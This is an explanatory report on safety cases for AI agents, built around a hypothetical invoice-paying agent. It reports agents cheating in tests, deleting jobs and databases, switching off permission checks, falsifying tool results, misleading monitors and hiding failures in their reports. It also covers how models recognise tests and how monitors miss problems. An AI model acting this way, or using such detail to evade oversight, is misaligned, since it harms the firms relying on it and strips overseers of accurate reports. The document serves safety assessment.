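| Pay whatever a known supplier asks | Known suppliers never overcharged | A known supplier bills for twice the goods it delivered |
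| Empty the queue every day | The agent could settle every invoice at once | An invoice the firm must hold until a dispute ends |

Testers need only a few tests to rule out a proxy on the list, because an agent that follows it will fail on most of the inputs designed to expose it. If the agent would fail on at least half of them, the chance of ten clean results in a row is below one in 1,000. Proxies that nobody listed are harder to rule out. Some are obvious only in hindsight, and pre-release audits did not anticipate the 2026 break-ins by Claude models. Even a tester who has spotted an ambiguity may not be able to predict how the model will resolve it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered.

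### How the inability argument strengthens the tests

A model that recognises a test and wants to pass it can behave well whatever its goals are. If the developer has shown that the model can't do this, passing the test is much stronger evidence about its goals.

Even modest doubt about the inability argument can greatly weaken the evidence from tests that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with the intended goal passes such tests 95% of the time, while a model that has a proxy goal and can't game the tests passes 1% of the time. A pass is then 95 times as likely under the intended goal as under the proxy. If there is a 10% chance that the model with the proxy goal can game the tests, in which case it would also pass 95% of the time, its overall chance of passing rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10%. The ratio then drops from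 95 to about 9.

In an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, Joe Carlsmith similarly separates the problem of an AI that fakes good behaviour from the problem of predicting how an honest AI will behave on new inputs. He considers the first problem harder. Once it is solved, researchers can study how a model generalizes much as they would study any other system that isn't trying to mislead them.

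To rely on behavioural tests, the developer has to cite the right inability. DeepMind's premise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the model lacks stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness. Poor stealth alone doesn't protect a behavioural test, because a model that knows it is being tested can do what the testers want, which requires hardly any stealth unless somebody is reading its reasoning. The main support for the tests is therefore evidence that the model can't tell them from real use.

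That evidence is hard to get for recent models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A model may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples. But it could clearly recognise tests when asked, so a safety case for such a model can't assume that it is unable to. The developer would have to make the tests look like real use and then show that the model can't tell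 the difference.

### Models that treat a test as a puzzle

A model can also behave differently in a test without doing so strategically. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers ran Gemini in three sets of artificial scenarios and examined its reasoning to see how it interpreted them. In one scenario, the model has 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, using a tool that points it in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The instructions forbid cheating, but the model can open the file that contains the number. Gemini frequently cheated, even when the instructions also allowed it to give up.

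Gemini often noticed that a scenario was artificial, but this hardly reduced its rate of unethical behaviour. Its behaviour depended on the purpose it saw in the scenario. It behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle, where breaking the rules might be the intended solution, or for fiction, where nothing had real consequences. Sometimes it identified an ethics test and manipulated the data anyway, apparently because it got carried away with what it called "an incredibly clever puzzle".

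The researchers found an association but did not prove that the puzzle reading caused the bad behaviour. They think Gemini probably did not plant such reasoning as an excuse, since a model that blackmails somebody fails the test whatever its reasons. If they are right, even a perfect scheming-inability argument would not rule out this distortion.

Because the distortion can increase or decrease misbehaviour in such tests, the researchers warn that the results often don't give even a one-sided bound on misbehaviour in deployment. A bad result is still a concern, because real work sometimes looks like a puzzle. For example, an invoice that no rule seems to fit might look like one. A developer can reduce the problem by making the scenarios less contrived, and can report separately on runs in which the model's reasoning mentions an artificial setting.

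### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%. If the invoice agent handles a million invoices a year, that still allows 300 wrong payments.

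The bound applies only to the kinds of input the tests included. Suppose 0.1% of real inputs are of a kind the developer never tested, and the model fails on half of them. These inputs alone add 0.1% × 50% = 0.05% to the failure rate, which is more than the bound from the tests. The total could be about 0.08%, or 800 wrong payments in a million.

Drawing the tests at random from real inputs would help. In a random sample of 10,000, about ten inputs would be of the kind missing from the current tests, and the model would fail on about five of them. The chance of seeing no such failure is only about 0.7%. More tests of the familiar kinds would not help. A million without a failure would lower the bound on the failure rate for those kinds to 0.0003%, but the missing kind would still add 0.05% to the overall rate.

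When random sampling isn't possible for the tests themselves, the developer can at least estimate how many real inputs fall outside them. In the worst case the model fails on every input of an untested kind, so:

overall failure rate ≤ failure rate on tested kinds + share of untested kinds

If someone sorts N randomly chosen real inputs and all of them belong to tested kinds, then untested kinds make up at most about 3/N of real inputs, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 clean tests and 10,000 sorted inputs, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.06%, but with only 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. The tests must also contain the kinds in realistic proportions, and the person sorting must know which features matter. Someone who sorted CoinRun levels by enemies and obstacles would have put a level with a moved coin in a familiar category.

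The tests must also be independent. A developer who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 results, but if each prompt nearly always leads to the same outcome, the bound is closer to 3/100 than to 3/10,000. The wording of the prompts also matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 25 rewrites of harmful queries, rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate based on a single wording is therefore weak evidence about the other ways users might ask for the same thing.

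Some researchers try to go beyond the 3/n bound by measuring near misses. They score each test input by how close the model came to failing, then extrapolate from the highest scores to estimate the worst case in a much larger deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains. They tested the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, scoring each prompt by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models.

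Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with traps. But the fine-tuning can correct only for rare inputs that occur in its larger pool of examples, so somebody still has to collect those inputs.

### Drawing the tests from real use

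Williams and colleagues developed a way to bring tests closer to deployment. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. They evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

This largely solved the problem of recognisable tests. On three measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. When the real frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method also correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts of the actual rates were no better on average than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model.

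The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. A safety case that relied on the forecast would have greatly underestimated how often this behaviour occurs.

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of such errors. They measured the effect of distribution shift by having the same model continue conversations from two different deployments and comparing the results. They measured the effect of an unrealistic test environment by comparing simulated and real behaviour on conversations from the same deployment. The unrealistic environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

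That is encouraging for a developer who replaces one chatbot with a slightly better one. It's weaker evidence for a model that gets new tools or a new job, since old conversations don't contain the situations these create. Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and databases, and testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools, and gave it a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool responses, among other aids. Another model, asked which of two runs was real, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator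 lacked these aids. A firm could test its invoice agent in the same way, with past invoices and a simulated payment system.

### Evidence from inside the model

If researchers could read a model's goal directly, they would depend less on having the right test inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a safety case needs. It describes 270 small networks trained to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. The counting rule requires as many opening as closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires the brackets to nest properly. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they disagreed about strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule.

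The researchers looked at attention patterns, which show the parts of the input that a network draws on. Patterns recorded only on familiar strings helped predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones. It was less clear how the patterns affected this behaviour. Disabling one type of pattern associated with the nesting rule made networks follow that rule *more* often, and a quarter of the components with this pattern changed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The prediction also relied on comparing hundreds of networks whose behaviour the researchers could check, whereas a developer usually has one large model and doesn't know which rule it will follow on new inputs.

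In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much interpretability tools help an auditor. They fine-tuned 720 small language models to make decisions by hidden rules, for example whether to buy a car. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict the rest. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, the best tools improved the auditor's accuracy by 3–5 percentage points, and several well-known tools did not reliably help. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool.

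A model that can't scheme has no strategy to protect, but its explanations can still be wrong, as Claude Opus 4.7's claims of authorisation were. So asking the model to explain itself isn't sufficient, even with an inability argument.

Researchers have had more success predicting what a model is about to do. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model programs to write in several steps. From 122 of its internal components, they could correctly describe the next step more than 90% of the time, three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began to write it. When they copied the same internal signal into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step there. The signal therefore represents what to do, independently of how to write it. Reading it could help a monitor stop an action before it happens,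 but it doesn't show which goal the model would pursue on an input it hasn't yet received. The prompts in these experiments had also spelled out the steps.

For now, internal evidence can add some support to behavioural tests and suggest new proxy goals to test for, but none of these results would justify dropping any kind of input from the tests.

### Options that are too dangerous to test

Carlsmith points out that the most important inputs are often the ones that nobody can test safely. Testing whether an AI would reject a real chance to take control means giving it that chance, and a failure might be impossible to undo. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He is concerned with AI systems that seek power, but the same problem arises with an agent that can shut down a hospital's computers or release a firm's entire cash reserve.

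He thinks that some leaps of this kind are manageable. Suppose a button would give an AI more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and the developer wants the AI never to press it. The AI has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The developer can train it not to press the button in other situations, leave fans of several other teams out of the training, and then check that it still doesn't press the button when it first meets those fans. If it passes this test and isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to behave differently with Dolphins fans.

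The example works because one group of fans is much like another. The step from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any that the developer can study, since on dangerous inputs the model has options it lacks on safe ones. An agent that has only made payments of up to $10,000 has never had the chance to bankrupt the firm. Carlsmith believes that some of this uncertainty may be impossible to remove, and he notes that people also face it when they give somebody great power for the first time. He recommends that developers avoid increasing a model's capabilities when they first give it dangerous options, because a more capable model may differ from the one they tested in ways that are hard to predict.

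Testers can get around the problem by giving the model a fake version of the dangerous option. Carlsmith doubts that this will work on an AI cleverer than its testers, because such an AI could see through the deception and wait for a real opportunity. That doubt doesn't apply to a model covered by an inability argument based on low situational awareness. If the invoice agent can't tell a copy of the payment system from the real one, the firm can offer it the entire cash reserve in the copy and watch what it does.

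The test is informative only to the extent that the copy resembles the real situation. The agent might treat an enormous balance as a puzzle, or the real crisis in which it could empty the account might look nothing like the one the testers imagined. The 3/n bound is also too weak for actions this damaging. If a single failure would bankrupt the firm, a bound of 0.03% per opportunity still allows about a 26% chance of bankruptcy over 1,000 opportunities. The developer should either keep such an action out of the agent's reach or support it with an argument that doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

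## Estimating harm from misbehaviour already observed

A developer can also argue that the kinds of misbehaviour it has already seen do limited harm, and that a severe kind nobody has seen yet is unlikely. For the invoice agent, the firm might point out that the agent handled a million invoices in a year and made 40 wrong payments, all of them small, and argue that anything worse would have been found by now. The firm can easily add up the 40 payments, but its claim that anything worse would have been found depends on how well it was looking.

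### Anthropic's reports from 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic has argued this way in a series of reports. It wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for possible later obligations. The report assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the company's current safety policy, concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6. Testers and staff had seen this model send unauthorised emails, aggressively collect login tokens and falsify the results of tools that failed. Anthropic thought that the model did nearly all of this simply to complete its assigned tasks, and that such behaviour was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

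For misbehaviour that nobody had seen, Anthropic relied partly on experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5, which people had used widely and sometimes for high-stakes work. If Opus 4.5 had consistently pursued a dangerous goal, there would probably have been warning signs, and Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability. Anthropic says this inference won't work for every future model, because it requires experience with a similarly trained model that is not dramatically less capable, and good visibility into how people used that model.

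Anthropic was less sure about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and it assumed that rare forms might exist in areas it hadn't tested. Some evidence for this came from Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business that was not designed to test alignment. It revealed mildly concerning behaviour that the main alignment tests had not led Anthropic to expect.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the continuity argument less weight because the model was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases. It also covers goal misgeneralization, under the name "proxy misalignment". Anthropic describes training examples that may each look harmless but together are unbalanced and teach the model the wrong lesson. The CoinRun levels fit this description well, since no single level was faulty.

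Anthropic accepts that proxy misalignment is hard to detect during training, but expects the harm to be less severe because it sees no reason for the resulting behaviour to be coherent, strategic or covert. It worries mainly that the situation that triggers a rare misaligned action will also happen to offer an opportunity for serious damage. This reasoning is fairly convincing for catastrophes that require many coordinated steps, but weaker for damage that takes a single action, since a model can delete a database without a coherent strategy.

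Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content, describes the change as a precaution prompted mainly by the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. Anthropic maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

| Report | Main models | Harm in scope | Rated risk |
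|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage, including inadvertent sabotage and innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Misaligned actions and their side effects, but not honest mistakes | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
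| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Misaligned computations that contribute to a catastrophe, but not honest mistakes | Low |

### The argument in the August 2026 report

The August report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider the computation unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Anthropic's constitution, which states the values it wants Claude to have. The computation doesn't have to be visible, so secret scheming counts even if the output looks harmless. Open misbehaviour can count too, as it can under Google DeepMind's definition.

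Anthropic then divides misalignment in two ways. It is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think that it exists, and otherwise *unknown*. It is *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it needs conditions narrow enough for the tests to have missed. "Severe" misalignment is any that could contribute to one of the catastrophes on Anthropic's list. The risk is the sum of three terms:

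covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown severe pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment

Each term is a product:

P(the misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's main claims each make one of these factors small:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
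|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | No separate claim | Low, allowing for how likely it is | Likely |

A proxy goal that produces good behaviour on every tested input and bad behaviour on a new one belongs in the last row. Anthropic is less confident about that row than about pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz finds the arguments for the row's claim weak and says they are mostly an appeal to experience, though he thinks the claim is probably true of catastrophic harm.

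In the August report, Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. It bases this on tests of abilities such as reasoning without visible text and disguising actions. This claim closely resembles the scheming-inability argument, and most of the case depends on it. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, Anthropic could not infer much from having seen none, and the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail. The inability argument therefore makes both the record of past behaviour and behavioural tests more trustworthy.

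### Whether the listed pathways include accidents

Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, most of which sound like deliberate sabotage. A model could do poor safety research in general, undermine particular safety projects, plant backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison those models' training data. It could copy itself outside the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

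The reports cover more than their names suggest, but their scope has varied. In February, Anthropic explicitly included a model that inadvertently distorts safety research. In April it excluded honest mistakes but kept the unintended side effects of misaligned actions. The August definitions also exclude honest mistakes and cover other harm whether or not anyone intended it. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the August threat model is about intentional harm in practice. As a counterexample, he cites the series of failures at OpenAI that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. He says most of the harm was incidental, including some accidental corruption of OpenAI's own training process.

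So accidental damage is in scope if a misaligned action causes it and it contributes to a catastrophe. The invoice agent's payments might meet the first condition but would never meet the second, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms like existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A firm that deploys Claude therefore can't cite the "low" rating as evidence that the model won't lose it $50 million, and needs to make its own estimate from its own records.

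Mowshowitz also objects to treating the eight pathways as representative. Anthropic built its safeguards with these pathways in mind, so good results on them are weak evidence about other pathways. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had set some pathways aside while designing the safeguards and checked them only afterwards, as researchers do when they test a model on data it was not trained on.

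### How much a quiet record proves

Suppose a model has a harmful tendency that should have shown itself λ times so far, on average. Suppose also that each occurrence has a probability d of being noticed and reported. If the occurrences are independent, then:

P(no reports, given the tendency) = e^(−λd)

Without the tendency there would certainly be no reports, if one ignores false alarms. A quiet record therefore multiplies the odds that the tendency is absent by e^(λd). Some invented numbers show how much this varies:

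| Tendency | λ | d | Quiet record multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and fairly common | 10 | 0.5 | 148 |
| Hidden and fairly common | 10 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Open, with a trigger that has hardly ever come up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |

The first two rows show why a lack of observed misbehaviour is stronger evidence of its absence when the misbehaviour would be open than when it would be hidden. A schemer picks the occasions when d is lowest, whereas for a model that cannot scheme, d depends on the firm's accounting and may be high or low. The third row shows that openness doesn't help if the model has hardly ever met the input that would trigger the misbehaviour, which is usually the case with goal misgeneralization.

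The 3/n bound on the failure rate changes in the same way. After n uses without a reported failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/(nd), where d is the fraction of failures that would be reported. Suppose the firm processes a million invoices and its accountants report no very large wrong payments. If they would notice 90% of such payments, the upper bound is about 3 in a million. If they would notice only 1%, it is 300 in a million.

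The firm can measure d by planting errors. It could put 200 wrong payments into the accounts, without telling the accountants which ones, and count how many they find. Anthropic tests its monitors in a broadly similar way. By Mowshowitz's account, the second stage of its monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards many real problems. In two of the tests, it discarded most of them.

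Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026, makes the same main claims as the February risk report. In its review, METR found some of the subclaims weak but agreed with the conclusion, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence against fast, conspicuous failures, since millions of conversations give them plenty of chances to occur and somebody would notice. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors or poisoned training data, which might do no visible damage until a later model uses them. A few weeks of use is also too short to provide much evidence about situations that come up once a year.

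### Open failures that went unnoticed

"No major incident" can also mean only that nobody has found one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins, including one by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic didn't know about that break-in when it published its two February reports on the model. The company's first search, in July, also missed it, even though the model had not hidden anything. The incident came to light in August while staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. It was far from a catastrophe and does not refute the February conclusion, but good visibility was one condition for the continuity argument, and Anthropic didn't have it in this case.

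Part of the reason was that nobody read most of the transcripts. Anthropic's monitors covered some kinds of internal use much more thoroughly than others. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led to the higher rating all happened in a kind of traffic of which the monitor sampled only 0.2%. If the monitor samples each exchange independently, it has about a 2% chance of seeing any part of a failure that lasts ten exchanges. The failure would have to last about 350 exchanges for the monitor to have an even chance of seeing it. Seeing a failure is also not enough if the model misleads the monitor, as Mythos 5 did with false statements.

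In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a log. If a sub-agent had quietly altered some results instead, Anthropic would probably not have noticed, and the

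 incident would be missing from any count of observed misbehaviour.

Similarly, the fault that disables a safeguard can also disable the record that would reveal it. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the contractors who rate Claude's answers had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while the filters for biological weapons were off. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught. The risk here is misuse by people, and a later search of the stored transcripts found no worrying cases. But the February report came out during this period, and in August Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for the affected risk from "very low" to "low".

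Since the incidents, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). This raises d for later months but not for earlier ones, so a developer should not combine the two periods as if they were equally well observed.

Models sometimes don't disclose a failure until they are asked about it. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes tests by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt asked a model to build a dataset of questions, and it produced a useless one in which every question contained its own answer. When he asked for samples, the model showed him neatly formatted ones and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it named the flaw at once. In other tests, models claimed to have done checks they had skipped, or played down errors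 well enough to fool the AI systems reviewing their work.

Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". It doesn't look like scheming, because the models disclose it as soon as someone asks, so tests of stealth may not detect it. But it lowers d when a developer relies on a model's account of its own work. It also weakens the claim that known misbehaviour only serves the assigned task, because appearing successful can require keeping failures out of the record. Greenblatt's tasks were harder and stranger than ordinary work, so the behaviour is probably less common in normal use. A firm can reduce the problem with little effort by routinely asking the agent what went wrong and checking a sample of the jobs it reports as finished.

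### Rare losses

Even a complete record can underestimate expected harm if most of that harm comes from rare events. Suppose the invoice agent's 40 wrong payments cost $500 each, or $20,000 for the year, and the agent also has a one in ten million chance of losing $5 million on any invoice. At a million invoices a year, the rare loss adds an average of $500,000 annually, so the expected loss is 26 times the recorded loss. But there is about a 90% chance that the large loss won't occur in the first year.

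Searching harder for the one bad invoice may not help much. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that training usually aims at good average performance, which can leave the probability of a rare disaster uncontrolled, and that there may be too many possible inputs to search for the ones that cause it. A developer who argues from observed harm should therefore cap the worst single loss some other way. If the payment system rejects anything above $50,000, the same one-in-ten-million failure adds at most $5,000 a year to the expected loss.

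### When the deployment changes

A record of misbehaviour reflects the deployment that produced it, including how much oversight there was. In its February report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if people are heavily involved in reviewing a model's work and the model can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks. It considers such harm highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight, depending on their goals and on how closely people monitor them. A company can move from the first situation towards the second without changing the model.

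For the invoice agent, several ordinary changes would make part of the record irrelevant:

| Change | Why the old record may not apply |
|---|---|
| New suppliers | They may send kinds of invoice that the agent has never seen, or learn which ones it pays without question |
| A tool for issuing refunds | The agent has had no opportunity to issue a wrong refund |
| No clerk approving large payments | The record shows what the agent and the clerk did together, so the errors that the clerk stopped are missing from the losses |
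| A new version of the model | Retraining may have replaced one proxy goal with another |

The firm can avoid the third problem by also recording what the agent tried to do. If two agents each made 40 wrong payments, but one attempted 500 and the other attempted 41, the first is a much worse candidate for working alone.

New versions are the hardest to judge, because developers release them often and have little experience with each. An older version's record can be a poor guide to a newer one. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions almost four times as often as the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had trained all three. Anthropic can still use the old record to decide what to test first, but it has to restart its count from zero for the 3/(nd) bound.

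## Limiting the harm a wrong goal can do

A developer can also argue that damage will stay within an accepted limit even if the model pursues a wrong goal. This is a control argument, and its advantage is that nobody has to know which goal the model has learned. For the invoice agent, the loss before somebody stops it is at most:

largest loss per payment × payments per hour × hours until somebody stops the agent

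An agent can't lose more than $10 million in payments if the payment system rejects anything above $50,000 and accepts at most 20 payments an hour, and the firm can stop the agent within ten hours. A firm willing to lose at most $1 million can lower the payment limit to $5,000 or make sure it can stop the agent within an hour. The bound holds only if something outside the agent enforces the limits. It also covers only payments, so an agent that can sign contracts needs a separate limit for those.

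Ordinary safety engineering offers several ways to create such bounds:

| Measure | Condition for open harm that it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stated range of permitted uses | Operators give the agent risky jobs and context | Attempts at forbidden uses fail and appear in the logs |
| Least necessary access | Operators supply more access than the job needs | The system refuses harmful actions and still allows the job |
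| Limits on speed and scale | Harm is complete before review, or many copies repeat an error | All copies together cannot exceed the limit |
| Reversible actions | Harm is complete before review | Staff restore realistic data after a realistic delay |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Harm is complete before review | Reviewers reject planted bad requests, and rejection blocks the action |
| Staged release | Many copies make the same error | Each stage includes the inputs that matter, and staff halt it when a planted failure appears |
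| Tested way to stop | Harm continues after somebody notices it | Drills measure the time to a complete stop |

None of these measures makes people better at recognising harm. Access restrictions and hard limits are especially valuable because they work even when nobody realises anything is wrong.

### Permitted uses and access

A stated range of uses should keep staff from giving an agent jobs that nobody has assessed, but a written rule does little by itself. Jarmak argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that the damage an agent can do depends on its credentials, tools and network connections, and that a warning in its prompt removes none of them. The firm therefore has to enforce the range by restricting the agent's permissions.

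According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically use all its tools, even those the current task doesn't require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything outside it. Jarmak would make read-only access the default and grant each write permission for one kind of action, on one target, for a limited time. Read access can be broader, since agents that see too little make poor decisions, but an agent can leak anything it can read.

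In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measured how much restricted access helps. They gave small language models routine jobs on nine database systems, such as freeing disk space or clearing out test data. The agents used the system's default account or, where one was possible, a restricted account set up along the lines the vendor recommends.

On Valkey, agents permanently destroyed original records in 48 of 432 trials with the default account and in none with the restricted one. Nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account could not use. On PostgreSQL, agents destroyed records in 21 of 432 trials with each account. The restricted account could not delete a table, but it could still delete rows. In the disk-space job, PostgreSQL blocked the agent from emptying or deleting a table, and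 in 6 of 36 trials the agent then deleted rows from the same table instead. Larger models may make such mistakes more or less often, but an account that can delete rows allows the same damage whichever model uses it.

Permission tests therefore have to cover every route to the harm. Jarmak recommends checking that the ordinary account cannot perform the forbidden action, and that an account with extra permission can perform the intended action but not related destructive ones.

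### Speed, scale and reversal

An agent can finish doing damage before anyone reads the first log entry. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that a coding agent allegedly made those deletions. With a limit of one deletion per second, deleting that many files would have taken more than 13 hours.

A limit on an agent's actions has to measure how much each action affects, because a single database command can delete a million rows. It also has to apply to all copies of the agent combined. If 1,000 invoice agents can each pay out $50,000 a day, the firm can lose $50 million a day without any agent exceeding its own limit.

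Backups can undo a great deal of damage. Kaya and colleagues scripted 22 typical mistakes and ran them on four database systems wherever they applied, with no AI model involved. Without backups, 68 combinations of mistake and system permanently destroyed protected records, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor documents. The conditions favoured recovery because nobody had made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake.

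A backup is much less useful if the agent can reach it. In the trials with default accounts, agents caused permanent losses 392 times, and in 215 of those they destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original data. Kaya and colleagues also describe a coding agent that deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club along with its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later because Amazon's support staff had access to another snapshot that the agent could not reach. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work.

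The chance to undo an action can also expire. The database system ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for 480 seconds by default, which doesn't help if somebody notices the deletion after ten minutes. A recovery test should therefore include a delay as long as detection usually takes. It should also check more than the data, because on two of the systems that Kaya and colleagues tested, restoring the backup left in place an administrator account that one of the scripted mistakes had created.

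### Approval, staged release and stopping

Backups cannot recover money that a supplier has already spent or data that an agent has sent to a stranger, so such actions need approval beforehand. Approval helps only if reviewers pay attention, and Jarmak warns that people who see a stream of nearly identical requests learn to approve them by reflex. It is better to ask for approval of a meaningful decision, such as a whole batch of payments to one supplier, than of every step. The firm can then test its reviewers by planting bad requests and counting how many they reject.

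The system also has to connect each approval to the right action. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash may carry out one approved action several times unless the system that issues approvals keeps count. Without that count, a clerk who approves one $40,000 payment might find that the agent has made it three times. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the exact content of the action and accepts it only once. Its designers added both rules after measurements showed they were necessary.

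Staged release limits how many copies can repeat an error before somebody notices. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to a random 1% of the machines that received it, that stage would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The first stage has to last long enough to include the inputs that matter. If a proxy goal causes trouble only with year-end invoices, a staged release that runs from January to March will not reveal it. Jarmak applies the same idea to authority, which a developer should widen one class of action at a time, so a good record of drafting payments doesn't count as evidence about sending them.

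Stopping an agent takes more than closing its program, because payments it has already scheduled will still go out. In their review of DeepMind's case, Barrett and colleagues note that safety-critical industries never rely on product tests alone and also assess an organisation's processes. A stop drill provides some evidence about those processes. The firm should set off a real alarm, preferably at a weekend, and record how long it takes to suspend the agent and cancel all its pending work. The formula for the worst loss should then use this measured time instead of the time in the emergency plan.

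### Safeguards that fail together

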